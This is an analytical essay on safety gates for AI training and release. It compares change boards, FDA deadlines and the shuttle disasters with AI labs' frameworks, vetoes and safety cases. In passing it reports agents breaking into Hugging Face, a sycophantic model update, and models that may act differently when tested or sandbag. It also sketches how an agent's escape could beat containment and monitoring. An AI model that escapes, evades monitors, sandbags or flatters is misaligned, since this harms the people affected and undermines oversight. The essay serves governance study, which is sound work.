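Many companies require a committee or a senior manager outside the team to approve changes to their software. DORA, a research programme on software delivery that is now part of Google, tested whether this helps. According to DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps* (2019), people whose organisations required such approval for significant changes were 2.6 times more likely to be in the lowest-performing group. DORA found no evidence that formal approval went with fewer failed changes. (One sentence in the report gives the opposite impression, by describing heavy approval as "negatively correlated" with failure rates, but it contradicts the rest of the discussion and is probably a slip.)

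DORA suggests that the boards do harm by encouraging large releases. If every approval takes two weeks, a team will save up its changes and submit them together. A bundle of 50 changes is more likely to break something than a single change, and the faulty change is harder to find. The survey data fitted this explanation.

The figures come from almost 1,000 people who answered a questionnaire about their own organisations in 2019. DORA had no list of everyone working in the field, so it recruited people through mailing lists and social media and asked them to pass the survey on. It sorted respondents into four groups by how often they released software, how long a change took to reach users, how quickly they recovered from failures and how many changes failed. The lowest group released software between once a month and once every six months, and about half of its changes failed. The report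 gives a 3% margin of error, but that calculation assumes a random sample, and DORA's sample wasn't random.

The survey can't show that the boards caused the poor performance. As DORA observes, companies often bring in a board because their releases keep failing. Suppose 100 companies have troubled software, 100 have healthy software, and boards make no difference to either. If 60 of the troubled companies and 20 of the healthy ones set up a board, 75% of companies with boards would be troubled, compared with 33% of those without.

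Organisation size may also explain some of the link. DORA found that organisations with more than 5,000 employees performed worse, and it blamed both their heavy procedures and their tangled software. The 2.6 figure also mixes speed with safety, because two of its four measures are about speed, and a board that takes time to decide automatically lowers them. The finding on failed changes is more useful for judging a safety gate, but it is weaker, because finding no benefit in a survey doesn't prove that there is none.

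Other researchers have found similar results. Forrester's *The New Change Management* found that sending every change to a board was not linked to better availability or fewer failures, although good change management in general was linked to much better availability. A British financial regulator found that boards approved more than 90% of the major changes they reviewed and that some had not rejected a single one in 2019, according to Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking*. The regulator doubted that such boards were effective. They may well approve changes without proper scrutiny, but a high approval rate isn't enough to show it. Teams that know what a board requires will fix most problems before they apply, which is what a good gate should achieve.

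DORA recommends that a colleague on the same team review each routine change, with automated tests to catch mistakes early. DORA's *Streamlining change approval* still gives the board a say in important decisions that trade speed to market against business risk, and releasing a new frontier model is clearly one of these. DORA's warning is more relevant to the hundreds of smaller changes that an AI company makes to a model's instructions and tools. DORA also found that respondents who understood their approval process were 1.8 times more likely to be in the best-performing group, a finding that probably applies to both kinds of decision.

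### Deadlines for drug reviews

In the United States, a company can't sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. By the early 1990s, reviews were slow enough to anger drug companies and patients. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, companies began to pay fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers, and the agency accepted deadlines in return. It had to finish most standard reviews in 12 months, later reduced to 10, and most reviews of the most important drugs in six. The agency can meet a deadline by refusing a drug or asking for more evidence, so in principle the deadlines speed up decisions without favouring approval.

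Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, examined what happened in practice. Approvals bunched up in the weeks just before the deadlines. The three researchers then compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times:

| What happened after approval | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 5.5 | 1.3 to 27.8 |
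| A new black-box warning, the FDA's most serious kind | 4.4 | 1.2 to 20.5 |
| Manufacturer discontinued at least one dosage form | 3.3 | 1.5 to 7.5 |

The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. An odds ratio of 5.5 means that the odds of a safety withdrawal were 5.5 times as high for drugs approved near the deadline. The confidence intervals are very wide because few drugs leave the market for safety reasons, so the true effect could be slight or very large.

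Clark Nardinelli, Michael Lanthier and Robert Temple of the FDA replied in the same journal that the study's data contained errors, and that their own analysis with corrected data showed no significant difference. Carpenter and his colleagues rechecked the data and maintained that the association held. There were so few withdrawals that moving a handful of drugs from one group to the other can change the result, so the original odds ratios are a poor guide to the size of the effect.

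Later studies give the researchers' side more support. In 2012, Carpenter and a different group of co-authors again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing and colleagues, 2017) covered 222 drugs that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010. Those approved close to the deadline had 1.9 times the rate of later safety events, with a confidence interval of 1.19 to 3.05. This effect is much smaller than the 2008 figures suggest, but the estimate is more precise and comes from a separate team.

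Even so, the deadline may not be the cause. Reviewers can approve an easy drug early, while a drug with worrying or ambiguous results will take them until the deadline. More of the drugs approved late would then have safety problems even if nobody had rushed. Downing and colleagues found fewer safety events among drugs that the FDA reviewed in under 200 days, which fits this explanation and is evidence against the idea that fast reviews are careless.

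The risk seems to come from fixing a date while doubts remain unresolved. A deadline puts pressure on the reviewer, rather than on developers as the error budget does, and the reviewer may have to choose between missing a target and accepting weak evidence. An AI company creates the same pressure when it announces a launch date before the safety tests are complete. One remedy is to let new evidence move the date. The FDA, for example, can add three months when a company submits a major amendment late in the review. Reviewers inside an AI company probably face more pressure than FDA reviewers, because they work for the business that wants to launch.

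### Challenger and Columbia

Before each space shuttle flight, NASA held a formal review in which contractors and managers at several levels had to certify that the craft was ready. On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the shuttle's booster rockets, advised against launching Challenger the next morning. They feared that the rubber O-rings in the boosters' joints would seal too slowly in the cold. They recommended waiting until the O-rings were at least 53°F (12°C), their temperature at the coldest previous launch.

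NASA's booster managers attacked the recommendation, and one asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Thiokol's managers left the conference call to talk privately. A senior executive told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then agreed to recommend a launch without giving the engineers a vote. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, and all seven crew members died.

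The review normally required a contractor to show that it was safe to fly. Roger Boisjoly, one of the Thiokol engineers, told the presidential commission that investigated the accident (Rogers Commission, 1986) that this time the engineers had to prove it was unsafe. They couldn't, because their evidence was incomplete. The people on the call had compared temperatures only among the flights with damaged O-rings. When the commission included every flight, it found that only four of the 21 launches at 61°F or above had shown O-ring damage, whereas every launch below 61°F had.

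NASA was under pressure to avoid delays because it had flown nine missions in 1985 and was aiming for 24 a year by 1990. After earlier O-ring damage, it had imposed a blocking rule, called a launch constraint, in July 1985, but the booster project manager waived it for every flight that followed. The officials who made the final decision to launch Challenger did not know about the constraint or the engineers' objection.

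No safety officer took part in the call on 27 January. The commission found that at two NASA centres the safety offices worked under the organisations whose work they were meant to check. It recommended a new safety office whose head would report directly to NASA's administrator, and NASA created one.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan disputes the idea that managers knowingly gambled with the crew's lives, and argues that they mostly followed NASA's rules. Each time a flight returned safely with damaged O-rings, the damage looked more acceptable, a process she calls the normalisation of deviance. Her account is more worrying for anyone who designs gates, because honest people can make a gate ineffective while completing all its paperwork.

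The same thing happened with the foam insulation on the shuttle's fuel tank. Pieces had broken off on many flights without causing a disaster, and managers came to treat foam as a maintenance problem. In January 2003 a piece hit Columbia's left wing during launch. Engineers wanted other government agencies to photograph the damage, but managers cancelled the effort. Columbia broke up as it returned to Earth on 1 February, killing its crew of seven. NASA was trying to meet a February 2004 date for a major stage of the International Space Station, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) concluded that schedule pressure had influenced NASA's decisions. The board also found that engineers again had to prove that the situation was unsafe.

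The reform after Challenger created a safety office, but its head had no direct authority over the shuttle's safety staff, who still depended for money on the programmes they checked. NASA had also granted waivers for 3,233 of the 4,222 components in the most critical categories, and more than a third of those waivers had gone ten years without review. The board called for an independent technical authority that would be funded by headquarters, have no responsibility for schedule or cost, and be the only body able to grant waivers from technical requirements.

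Accident investigators work backwards from a disaster, which makes the warnings look clearer than they were. NASA flew the shuttle 135 times, and engineers must have raised many concerns that came to nothing, so two accidents can't show how often an overruled objection turns out to be right. But both investigations traced how the engineers' objections were overruled, and they found the same weaknesses 17 years apart, after NASA had tried to correct them. An AI company can check for these weaknesses before an accident by asking who pays its safety reviewers and whether they have to prove danger to stop a launch.

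### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Google can count failed requests and the FDA can count withdrawn drugs, but nobody has a comparable count of how often a model would deceive its users or exceed its authority. Laboratory tests of cold O-rings were good evidence of how they would behave on the launch pad, whereas a model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. With weaker measures, an AI company will find it harder to set a condition that both sides accept, and will more easily end up in the kind of argument that Thiokol's engineers lost before the Challenger launch.

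The other industries can usually limit the damage when a gate fails. Google can withdraw a bad release within minutes. The FDA can take a drug off the market, though too late for the patients it has already harmed. OpenAI could roll back its sycophantic update, but it couldn't undo its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. A company also can't get a model's weights back once it has published them or thieves have copied them. An error budget allows some failures and tightens the rules afterwards, which is reasonable only if everyone can recover from the first serious failure.

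AI products also change more between reviews. A drug has the same chemical formula ten years after its approval, so evidence about it accumulates. An AI company can retrain a model, rewrite its standing instructions or connect it to new tools within weeks, and any of these changes can undermine the last review. GPT-4o had been on the market for nearly a year when the April 2025 update made it sycophantic. Reviewing only new models would have missed that update, but sending every such change to a senior committee could cause the delays and oversized releases that DORA warns about. The most practical compromise is probably to run automated tests on every change and save the slow, independent review for changes that give a model new abilities or new access. Someone must still decide which changes need that review, and the product team will usually know most about them.

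## What do AI companies' gates block, and who can refuse?

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires a full safety review of every frontier model the company plans to release, and of any agent that only its own staff will use if it is substantially more capable than earlier ones. An existing model needs a new review if OpenAI significantly changes how people can use it, for example by publishing its weights, or if an update makes it unexpectedly more capable. When the rules are unclear, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a committee of company leaders, decides whether a model needs a full review. The framework covers very large-scale harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

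On the question of what needs a review, SAG has the final word. On whether a model may go ahead, it only advises.

### What "High" and "Critical" stop

The framework blocks different things at each of its two levels of dangerous capability. In cybersecurity, a model is "High" if it can carry out a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target, or automatically find and exploit useful software flaws. It is "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or invent and carry out a new kind of attack when given only a goal.

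A "High" rating has different consequences in each area. In biology and chemistry, OpenAI must protect the model's weights and have safeguards against misuse before it releases the model, but its staff can use the model in the meantime. In cybersecurity, OpenAI must also have safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large numbers of staff use it. In AI self-improvement, a model is rated "High" if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. The framework lists only security controls for such a model, although a general clause still requires OpenAI to minimise the risk before release.

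At the much stricter "Critical" level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet the standard for that level. As of April 2025, it hadn't specified them, and it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

That turned out to be optimistic. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*, OpenAI said in August 2026 that its unreleased model Astra might have reached "Critical" in cybersecurity, and it kept work on the model paused until that work met a tougher security standard. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that the company was rewriting the framework at the same time. So OpenAI was still deciding what a "Critical" model required when it may already have had one. It's hard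 to write detailed safeguards for abilities nobody has seen yet, but a team that wants to keep working on a finished model has a strong interest in what the new standard says.

### From a test score to a decision

The review begins with automated tests. For each test, OpenAI sets in advance a score that would suggest the model has reached a threshold. The results go to SAG in a Capabilities Report. SAG can find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it hasn't, or ask for a "deep dive", which might involve outside experts or a laboratory study. A high score alone doesn't determine the finding, because SAG also considers how good the tests were.

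If the model has crossed a threshold, SAG also needs a Safeguards Report. The report describes how the model could cause severe harm in the planned use, which safeguards would prevent it, how well they work and how much risk remains. SAG can then recommend release, ask for more testing of the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose stronger ones or a more limited release. Under the framework, SAG should keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

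OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision and can accept the remaining risk. An appendix to the framework defines leadership as the chief executive or a person he designates.

SAG's membership affects how independent its advice is. In April 2025 its chair was Sandhini Agarwal, who had been at OpenAI for five years, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. A company spokesperson said SAG's leaders serve one-year terms to balance continuity with fresh views. Rotation makes it harder for a committee to grow too comfortable with its past decisions, but it also means that a chair may soon go back to working for people whose models she has reviewed.

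The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) oversees these decisions. It is part of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company. Under the terms on which Delaware's attorney general accepted OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, the SSC can require safeguards, up to halting a release, even when the company's own thresholds would allow the release. Its members are part-time directors, so they can use that power only if someone tells them about the problem in time.

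### Three stages, and a second framework

The Preparedness Framework mostly covers release. On 18 November 2026 OpenAI described a broader system that covers research, internal deployment and external deployment. Between stages, safety reviewers consider whether the combined protections are enough for what the model can do and what it can reach.

OpenAI's protections change as a model moves from research to practical use inside the company. During research, OpenAI can't yet rely on the model to behave well, so it trains the model without live internet access and isolates the computers it runs on. Once staff use the model for practical work, it needs more access, so safety depends more on the model's own behaviour. The company says it monitors every internal use that involves tools.

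The November statement is vague about who conducts the reviews. It says OpenAI's determinations "may be reviewed" with SAG and overseen by the SSC, which seems to leave the company free to choose which ones the two bodies see.

OpenAI also has a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with California and European Union law. When it published this framework in May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation for managing the most serious risks. The newer framework covers some risks that the older one leaves out, such as a model's use in campaigns to manipulate public opinion. It also sets a much lower threshold for what counts as severe, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident.

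Under its blocking rule, OpenAI doesn't deploy a model until it has added enough protection to bring the remaining risk down to an acceptable level. When it does deploy, it has to write down why the risk is acceptable and what could make that judgement wrong. The document that sets this rule doesn't put a number on "acceptable", and OpenAI describes its tiers for manipulation and most of those for loss of control as exploratory.

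Managers can also change the rules. The head of safety systems, the general counsel, SAG and several others can propose an amendment, and the legal department runs the process. Material changes go to the SSC and to the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary "for oversight", and the company publishes its reasons within 30 days. These steps make it hard to weaken a rule secretly, but they don't amount to requiring the board's consent.

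### Vetoes, dissents and performance reviews

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a set of guidelines that would give several people the power to refuse. The paper argues that a company should have structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier RL run. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI calls "an aspirational north star".

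Under the guidelines, the training team first argues that the run is safe. Someone outside the team then looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissent with a separate estimate of the risk, and the team has to answer it, as Bu Shuqing explains in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. The case next goes to senior leaders, including the head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom can veto the run.

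A required dissent addresses one of the problems at Thiokol on the night before the Challenger launch, when engineers had one evening to build their case against flying. It gives someone the job of arguing against a training run and the time to do it. But people can discount an objection when they know its author had to object. Required dissent will help most if dissenters have enough time and access to find things the training team missed, and if someone tracks how often a dissent changes a plan.

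Separate vetoes are more powerful than a vote, provided the people who hold them judge independently. Suppose each of three leaders would recognise and refuse a dangerous run 60% of the time. If they judge independently, all three will approve it only 6.4% of the time (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4). If two of them follow the third, that rises to 40%. However, independent vetoes also stop more safe runs. If each leader would wrongly refuse a safe run 10% of the time, three independent leaders would stop 27% of safe runs.

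Of the three, the research leader is the least likely to refuse, because the run belongs to her own department. The guidelines are meant to change that by making the senior people in charge of a run responsible for its safety case and for the response to any incident. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) reports that this responsibility would count in their performance reviews. Approving a weak case could then hurt a research vice president's review. How much depends on the weight given to safety relative to getting a better model out on time, which OpenAI hasn't announced. Leaders may also avoid looking for incidents if finding one would hurt their reviews. The guidelines partly address this by calling for tamper-proof records of what agents did, and for leaders to be judged on how they respond to an incident as well as on whether one happens.

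Two of the stops don't require a meeting. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert within a set time, the affected run should pause automatically. The company should also be ready to pause every related run at once if a new discovery, such as a security hole, undermines a safety case. According to Bu, the SSC and other internal overseers should have access to the safety cases, and auditors should be able to check the claims in them.

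Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI policy, welcomed the plan in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* and thought that full implementation would put the company "miles ahead of where we are today". But he would also give vetoes to the board and technical staff, so that the power to refuse isn't concentrated at one level of management. This is a good objection, because senior leaders hear the same commercial news and attend the same meetings, which makes their three vetoes less independent than they appear.

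OpenAI called these guidelines initial and said it expected them to change. By November it had introduced safety cases and was demanding stronger evidence of good behaviour during training. The vetoes, dissents and performance reviews were recommendations in September. OpenAI said it was putting the guidelines into practice, but that doesn't establish that any leader has yet vetoed a run. The guidelines cover only RL training, as The Indian Express points out. They don't give the head of safety or the chief scientist a veto over a release.

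### What ordinary employees can do

An engineer who thinks a model is unsafe has no veto, but she can find out what the reviewers concluded. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, employees can ask for a summary of a model's test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's (SAG) recommendation, except where the information is very sensitive. They can also report suspected breaches of the framework. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) asks employees to escalate AI safety concerns that they haven't been able to resolve with colleagues, and it prohibits retaliation. The policy doesn't count "honest feedback or performance management" as retaliation, which is reasonable because a company must still be able to criticize the work of staff who have raised concerns. But an employee who gets a poor review after objecting might find it hard to show whether it was honest feedback or retaliation.

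Some months before the Hugging Face attack, two OpenAI employees wrote to top executives to warn that monitoring of new models during testing was inadequate, according to a New York Times investigation republished by DT Next. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time, and the employees say nobody added any protection. The Times saw the messages, so its account doesn't rest only on the memories of anonymous sources. OpenAI says it takes such concerns seriously and has internal channels for them.

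According to the same report, Greg Brockman, the company's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made many of the day-to-day decisions about security. The employees complained about how the company ran its tests, so their complaint concerned a risk that arises before SAG has any results to review.

### Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer, whose job is to make sure the company designs and follows its Responsible Scaling Policy properly. Under the 2025 edition of the policy, he and the chief executive decided together whether a more capable model had adequate safeguards. Before going ahead, they had to share the decision and the evidence with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic.

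Neither the board nor the Trust had a routine veto, because Anthropic shared decisions with them without needing their permission. The board approves changes to the policy after consulting the Trust, and the Trust can choose a majority of the directors. The Trust could therefore replace a board that tolerated reckless releases, but that's a slow way to stop a particular model. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a comparison of company policies as they stood in 2025, describes escalation to both bodies as Anthropic's route for high-risk cases.

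Version 3 of the policy took effect in February 2026 and put more weight on risk reports, which Anthropic promised to publish every three to six months. Each report covers what the company's models can do, how they might cause a catastrophe and what protections are in place, and gives an estimate of the overall risk. In some circumstances, outside experts review the report with few or no redactions. The reports give a fuller picture than a separate check on each threshold, and outsiders can dispute the reasoning. But they are a less definite gate, because a regular report doesn't by itself delay anything. The new version also dropped a pledge to pause development when safeguards were inadequate.

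Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels", which are similar to OpenAI's thresholds, and "alert thresholds" meant to give warning before a model reaches a critical level. When a model reaches an alert threshold, the company draws up a response plan for approval by a governance body, such as its AGI Safety Council or its Responsibility and Safety Council. The word "approval" suggests that this body does more than advise. The framework names the councils only as examples, so an outsider can't tell which of them would decide a given case. Under the September 2025 version, Google DeepMind reviews a safety case before releasing a model that has reached a critical level. That version also extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

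Meta's Frontier AI Framework, published in February 2025, has the plainest rules. If a model would uniquely enable one of the catastrophes Meta has listed, the risk is "critical" and Meta stops developing the model. If the model would make such a catastrophe much easier but wouldn't be enough on its own, the risk is "high" and Meta doesn't release it. In both cases, Meta can proceed once safeguards bring the risk down. A leadership team makes the decision. Because of the word "uniquely", Meta could keep developing a dangerous model if another company's model was already just as useful to an attacker.

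xAI, the maker of Grok, has published much less about who decides. Its Risk Management Framework of August 2025 said that it intended to assign an owner to each risk. On the other hand, it gave actual numbers, which is rare. To be released, a model had to lie less than half the time on a public honesty test called MASK. A number like that leaves little room for argument about whether a model has passed, but this one would let through a model that lied in 49% of cases.

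The main rules at each stage compare as follows. OpenAI's entries for "High" and "Critical" models follow the 2025 framework, which the company began rewriting in August 2026.

| Stage and company | What waits | Condition for going ahead | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can overrule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, OpenAI (guideline, partly introduced) | A frontier RL run | A safety case and an answer to the dissent | Training team, with a dissenter from outside it | Senior leaders, each with a veto | No override described; the SSC can inspect the case |
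| Training, OpenAI | Further work on a "Critical" model | Safeguards that meet a "Critical" standard | SAG | Leadership | Board |
| Training, Meta | Further work on a "critical" model | Lower risk | Reviewers inside Meta | Leadership team | Not specified |
| Internal deployment, OpenAI | Practical use by staff | A safety review | SAG, in at least some cases | Leadership | Board |
| Internal deployment, Google DeepMind | Large-scale use of models that could greatly speed up AI research | A safety case | Staff who prepare the case | A governance council | Not specified |
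| Release, OpenAI | A "High" model | Safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk | SAG | Leadership | SSC or full board |
| Release, Anthropic (2025 edition) | A more capable model | Adequate safeguards | Staff who prepare the reports | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board; the Trust indirectly |
| Release, Google DeepMind | A model at a critical level | A safety case | Staff who prepare the case | A governance council | Not specified |
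| Release, Meta | A "high" model | Lower risk | Reviewers inside Meta | Leadership team | Not specified |

Only OpenAI's entries include a veto for individual leaders, and that veto is the least settled rule in the table. Elsewhere, the same senior people can approve or refuse. Training gates are rarer than release gates, which fits METR's count, where fewer companies had conditions for halting development than for halting deployment.

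### How outsiders score the rules

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by the French non-profit SaferAI, grades twelve companies' frameworks in more detail, using 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The criteria cover how a company identifies risks, analyses them, responds to them and governs the whole process. The governance criteria include whether each risk has a named owner and whether the company has a procedure for deciding to go ahead or stop.

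The scores ran from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%, so matching the leaders would close only part of the gap. Hardly any companies had given a number for the risk they would tolerate, or specified the capabilities at which they would pause development. OpenAI's "acceptable level" is a typical example of a risk threshold with no figure.

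These grades are based on companies' written frameworks rather than their conduct, so a careful company with a short framework might score lower than a careless one with a well-drafted framework. The percentages also depend on how the researchers weighted their criteria, and they predate OpenAI's September guidelines and Anthropic's current policy. The low scores are still informative about blocking rules in particular, because an unwritten rule is easy to change during an argument about a launch.

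### Who the reviewers answer to

A head of safety with a veto may hesitate to use it against their boss. This concern became relevant at OpenAI in 2026, when the company merged safety and research under Amelia (Mia) Glaese, its new vice president of research and safety. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) reported in July that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, had decided to leave soon after the merger, amid wider leadership changes. Saachi Jain now holds his post.

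The case for the merger is that safety staff can do more if they work with researchers from the start. A separate team that sees a model just before launch can delay it, but can't easily change how it learned to behave. The flattery in GPT-4o came from a training signal, and the best time to object was when someone proposed adding it. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that demands on safety were growing because the company was training models faster and releasing them more often. When releases are only weeks apart, there is less time for a long review before each one.

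The newsletter aidatumpoint argued against this reporting structure in *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety*. Safety teams report to Glaese, and Glaese reports to Chen, whose department trains the models. If Jain refused a run, superiors who disagreed would have influence over her budget, her staff and perhaps her career. The space shuttle's safety staff were in much the same position before the Columbia accident.

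The merger could also make the vetoes in the September guidelines less independent. If Glaese reviews a run as the vice president of research and Jain reviews it as the head of safety, two of the three named vetoes belong to people in the same chain of command. The third belongs to the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who is also a leader of the company's research. In the earlier example, the chance of approving a dangerous run would be between 6.4% and 40%, and closer to 40% the more the three defer to one another.

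OpenAI's record doesn't settle the argument. The ignored warnings about monitoring came months before July, so probably under the old, separate structure, which evidently didn't give safety concerns enough force. After the merger, the company withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, and Jain explained the decision in public. In August, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*, Glaese told reporters that training runs had to meet the new requirements and said, "that's how long people are unable to proceed with their workloads". These are encouraging signs, but journalists, regulators and customers were all watching at the time. It will be harder for the company to withhold a model or pause training when scrutiny has eased and a competitor is about to launch.

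It has also become less clear who prepares the evidence on catastrophic risks. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had divided its Preparedness team, which assessed these risks, among other teams. The company denied disbanding the team and said that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement reported to Jain, according to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). The dispute is partly about wording, because a spokesperson had already said in April 2025 that several teams shared the work. Specialists may well know their areas better than a central team would, but SAG's decisions depend on the reports it receives, and it needs someone who will notice when one is late or incomplete.

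A company can have both early safety involvement and independent review by assigning them to different people. Microsoft's security process used an adviser for early guidance and a separate central team for the final review. OpenAI could likewise keep most of its safety staff inside research and give the veto to a small group that reports to the SSC and whose budget the research department doesn't control. The group would know less about each model than the people who trained it, so it would need access to the safety case, any dissent and the training records.

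## What evidence must a team produce to pass?

A leader who can veto a training run must rely largely on what the training team shows her. Under OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines, that material would ideally be presented in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted this method in 1965. The aerospace, defence and self-driving car industries have since adopted it too. How well it works for AI depends on what a company can find out about a model before letting the work continue.

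### Claim, argument and evidence

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts. The objective is the claim the team must establish, usually that some risk is below a limit. The evidence is what the team has observed, such as test results, and the argument explains why that evidence supports the claim. The scope states the conditions under which the argument holds, including who can use the model and which safeguards are running.

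In one example, a system is safe enough to release if its chance of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people is below one in ten million per year. The developer's evidence includes test results, reports from outside red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) and a forecast of how much more capable the model could become after release.

The objective has to concern an outcome, because a statement about the team's work, such as "We ran the standard tests", could be true of a dangerous model. A team that shows it followed the company's safety framework must also explain why a model that satisfies the framework is safe enough.

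A safety case also goes out of date. The example leaves a margin for a year of better prompts and tools and for some extra training, after which the developer must write a new case. This matters a great deal for an RL run because the run is itself extra training, so the resulting model won't be quite the one the team tested.

### A short case for continuing an RL run

Suppose a company has trained a coding agent for three weeks and wants to continue for two more. The agent practises on sealed computers with no internet access. The company's main worry is that the agent will get out and break into someone else's system. A very short safety case might look like this:

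| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Objective | The chance of a break-in during the next two weeks is at most 1 in 1,000 |
| Scope | Current practice tasks, tools and monitor; no internet. The case lapses if any of these change |
| Claim about alignment | The chance that the model makes a serious attempt to get out is at most 20% |
| Evidence | No serious attempt in 15 comparable runs |
| Claim about containment | An attempt has at most a 5% chance of getting through |
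| Evidence | Strong models made 60 attempts and all failed |
| Claim about monitoring | The monitor has at most a 10% chance of missing a break-out |
| Evidence | Staff staged 30 break-outs, and the monitor caught all of them in time |

The argument is that a break-in requires all three protections to fail, so the team multiplies the chances:

0.20 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.001, or 1 in 1,000

A good dissenter would challenge this multiplication first, because it assumes that the protections fail independently. A model capable enough to get through the containment may also be able to avoid the monitor. If the monitor missed half of the successful break-outs, the risk would be 1 in 200. The calculation also assumes a single attempt. If copies of the model made a total of 100 attempts, each with an independent 5% chance of getting through the containment, at least one would almost certainly succeed.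 The Hugging Face break-in involved hundreds of agents, so the team would need a good answer to the objection about repeated attempts.

### How many clean tests are enough?

The percentages in the table come from a simple rule. Suppose a model fails each test with probability p, and the tests are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

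(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. A team that wants to show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 therefore needs about 3,000 runs without a failure. If the true rate were any higher, the team would have had at least a 95% chance of seeing a failure in those runs. One failure in 3,000 runs raises the bound to about 1 in 630, and the team would then need about 4,700 runs in total, with no further failures, to lower it to 1 in 1,000.

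By the same rule, 15 clean runs give a bound of about 20%, 60 failed attacks give 5% and 30 successful catches give 10%. The example needs only 105 observations because it spreads the burden over three protections. (The team can't claim 95% confidence in the final figure, though. Any of the three bounds could be wrong, so the guaranteed confidence is only about 86%.)

Developers can't show by observation alone that the most extreme risks are low enough. Demonstrating the limit of one in ten million per year that way would take about 30 million years of operation without a catastrophe. A developer has to argue why the catastrophe can't happen and use tests to check the steps of that argument.

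A low failure rate may also permit many failures. A model that fails once in 1,000 tasks will fail about 10,000 times in ten million. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) addresses this problem for a training method in which AI systems argue against each other before a judge. The developer must show that training keeps mistakes to a small fraction of cases, that the rate won't drift above a limit as the model continues to learn in use, and that the system can't cause an unacceptable outcome at that rate. The last claim is plausible for research advice that several people check, but not if one mistake is enough for a model to break into a hospital's computers.

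The rule also requires independent tests. A team might reach 3,000 runs by repeating 30 tasks 100 times each. If the model behaves the same way every time a task is repeated, the team has effectively run 30 tests, and the bound is about 1 in 10.

### Tests of abilities and safeguards

The simplest safety case is that a model can't do the dangerous thing even if it tries, which Buhl and colleagues call an inability argument. Most capability thresholds rely on this reasoning, and it can be convincing when a model does badly on tests much easier than a real attack. But a low score may only mean that the testers wrote poor prompts or gave the model too few tools. A capable model might also underperform on purpose. In its hypothetical safety cases of 2024, Anthropic imagined a model whose developers couldn't rule this out.

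As models improve, the inability argument will eventually become false, and the developer will have to argue instead that its safeguards work or that the model won't use its abilities to cause a catastrophe. OpenAI reached this point with Astra in August 2026, when it could no longer rule out a "Critical" level of hacking ability.

To test safeguards against misuse, a company usually sends a model harmful requests and counts the refusals. Anthropic argued in a paper of 13 November 2026 that single prompts and refusal rates may reveal little about real use, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. A model may refuse a blunt request but give the same information to someone who changes the context gradually over a long conversation. Red-teamers can look for such workarounds. Finding one proves that the safeguard can be bypassed,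 but the significance of finding none depends on the red-teamers' skill and the time they spent, so a report should state both. For an RL run with no outside users, these tests matter much less than tests of the model's own behaviour.

### Tests of behaviour

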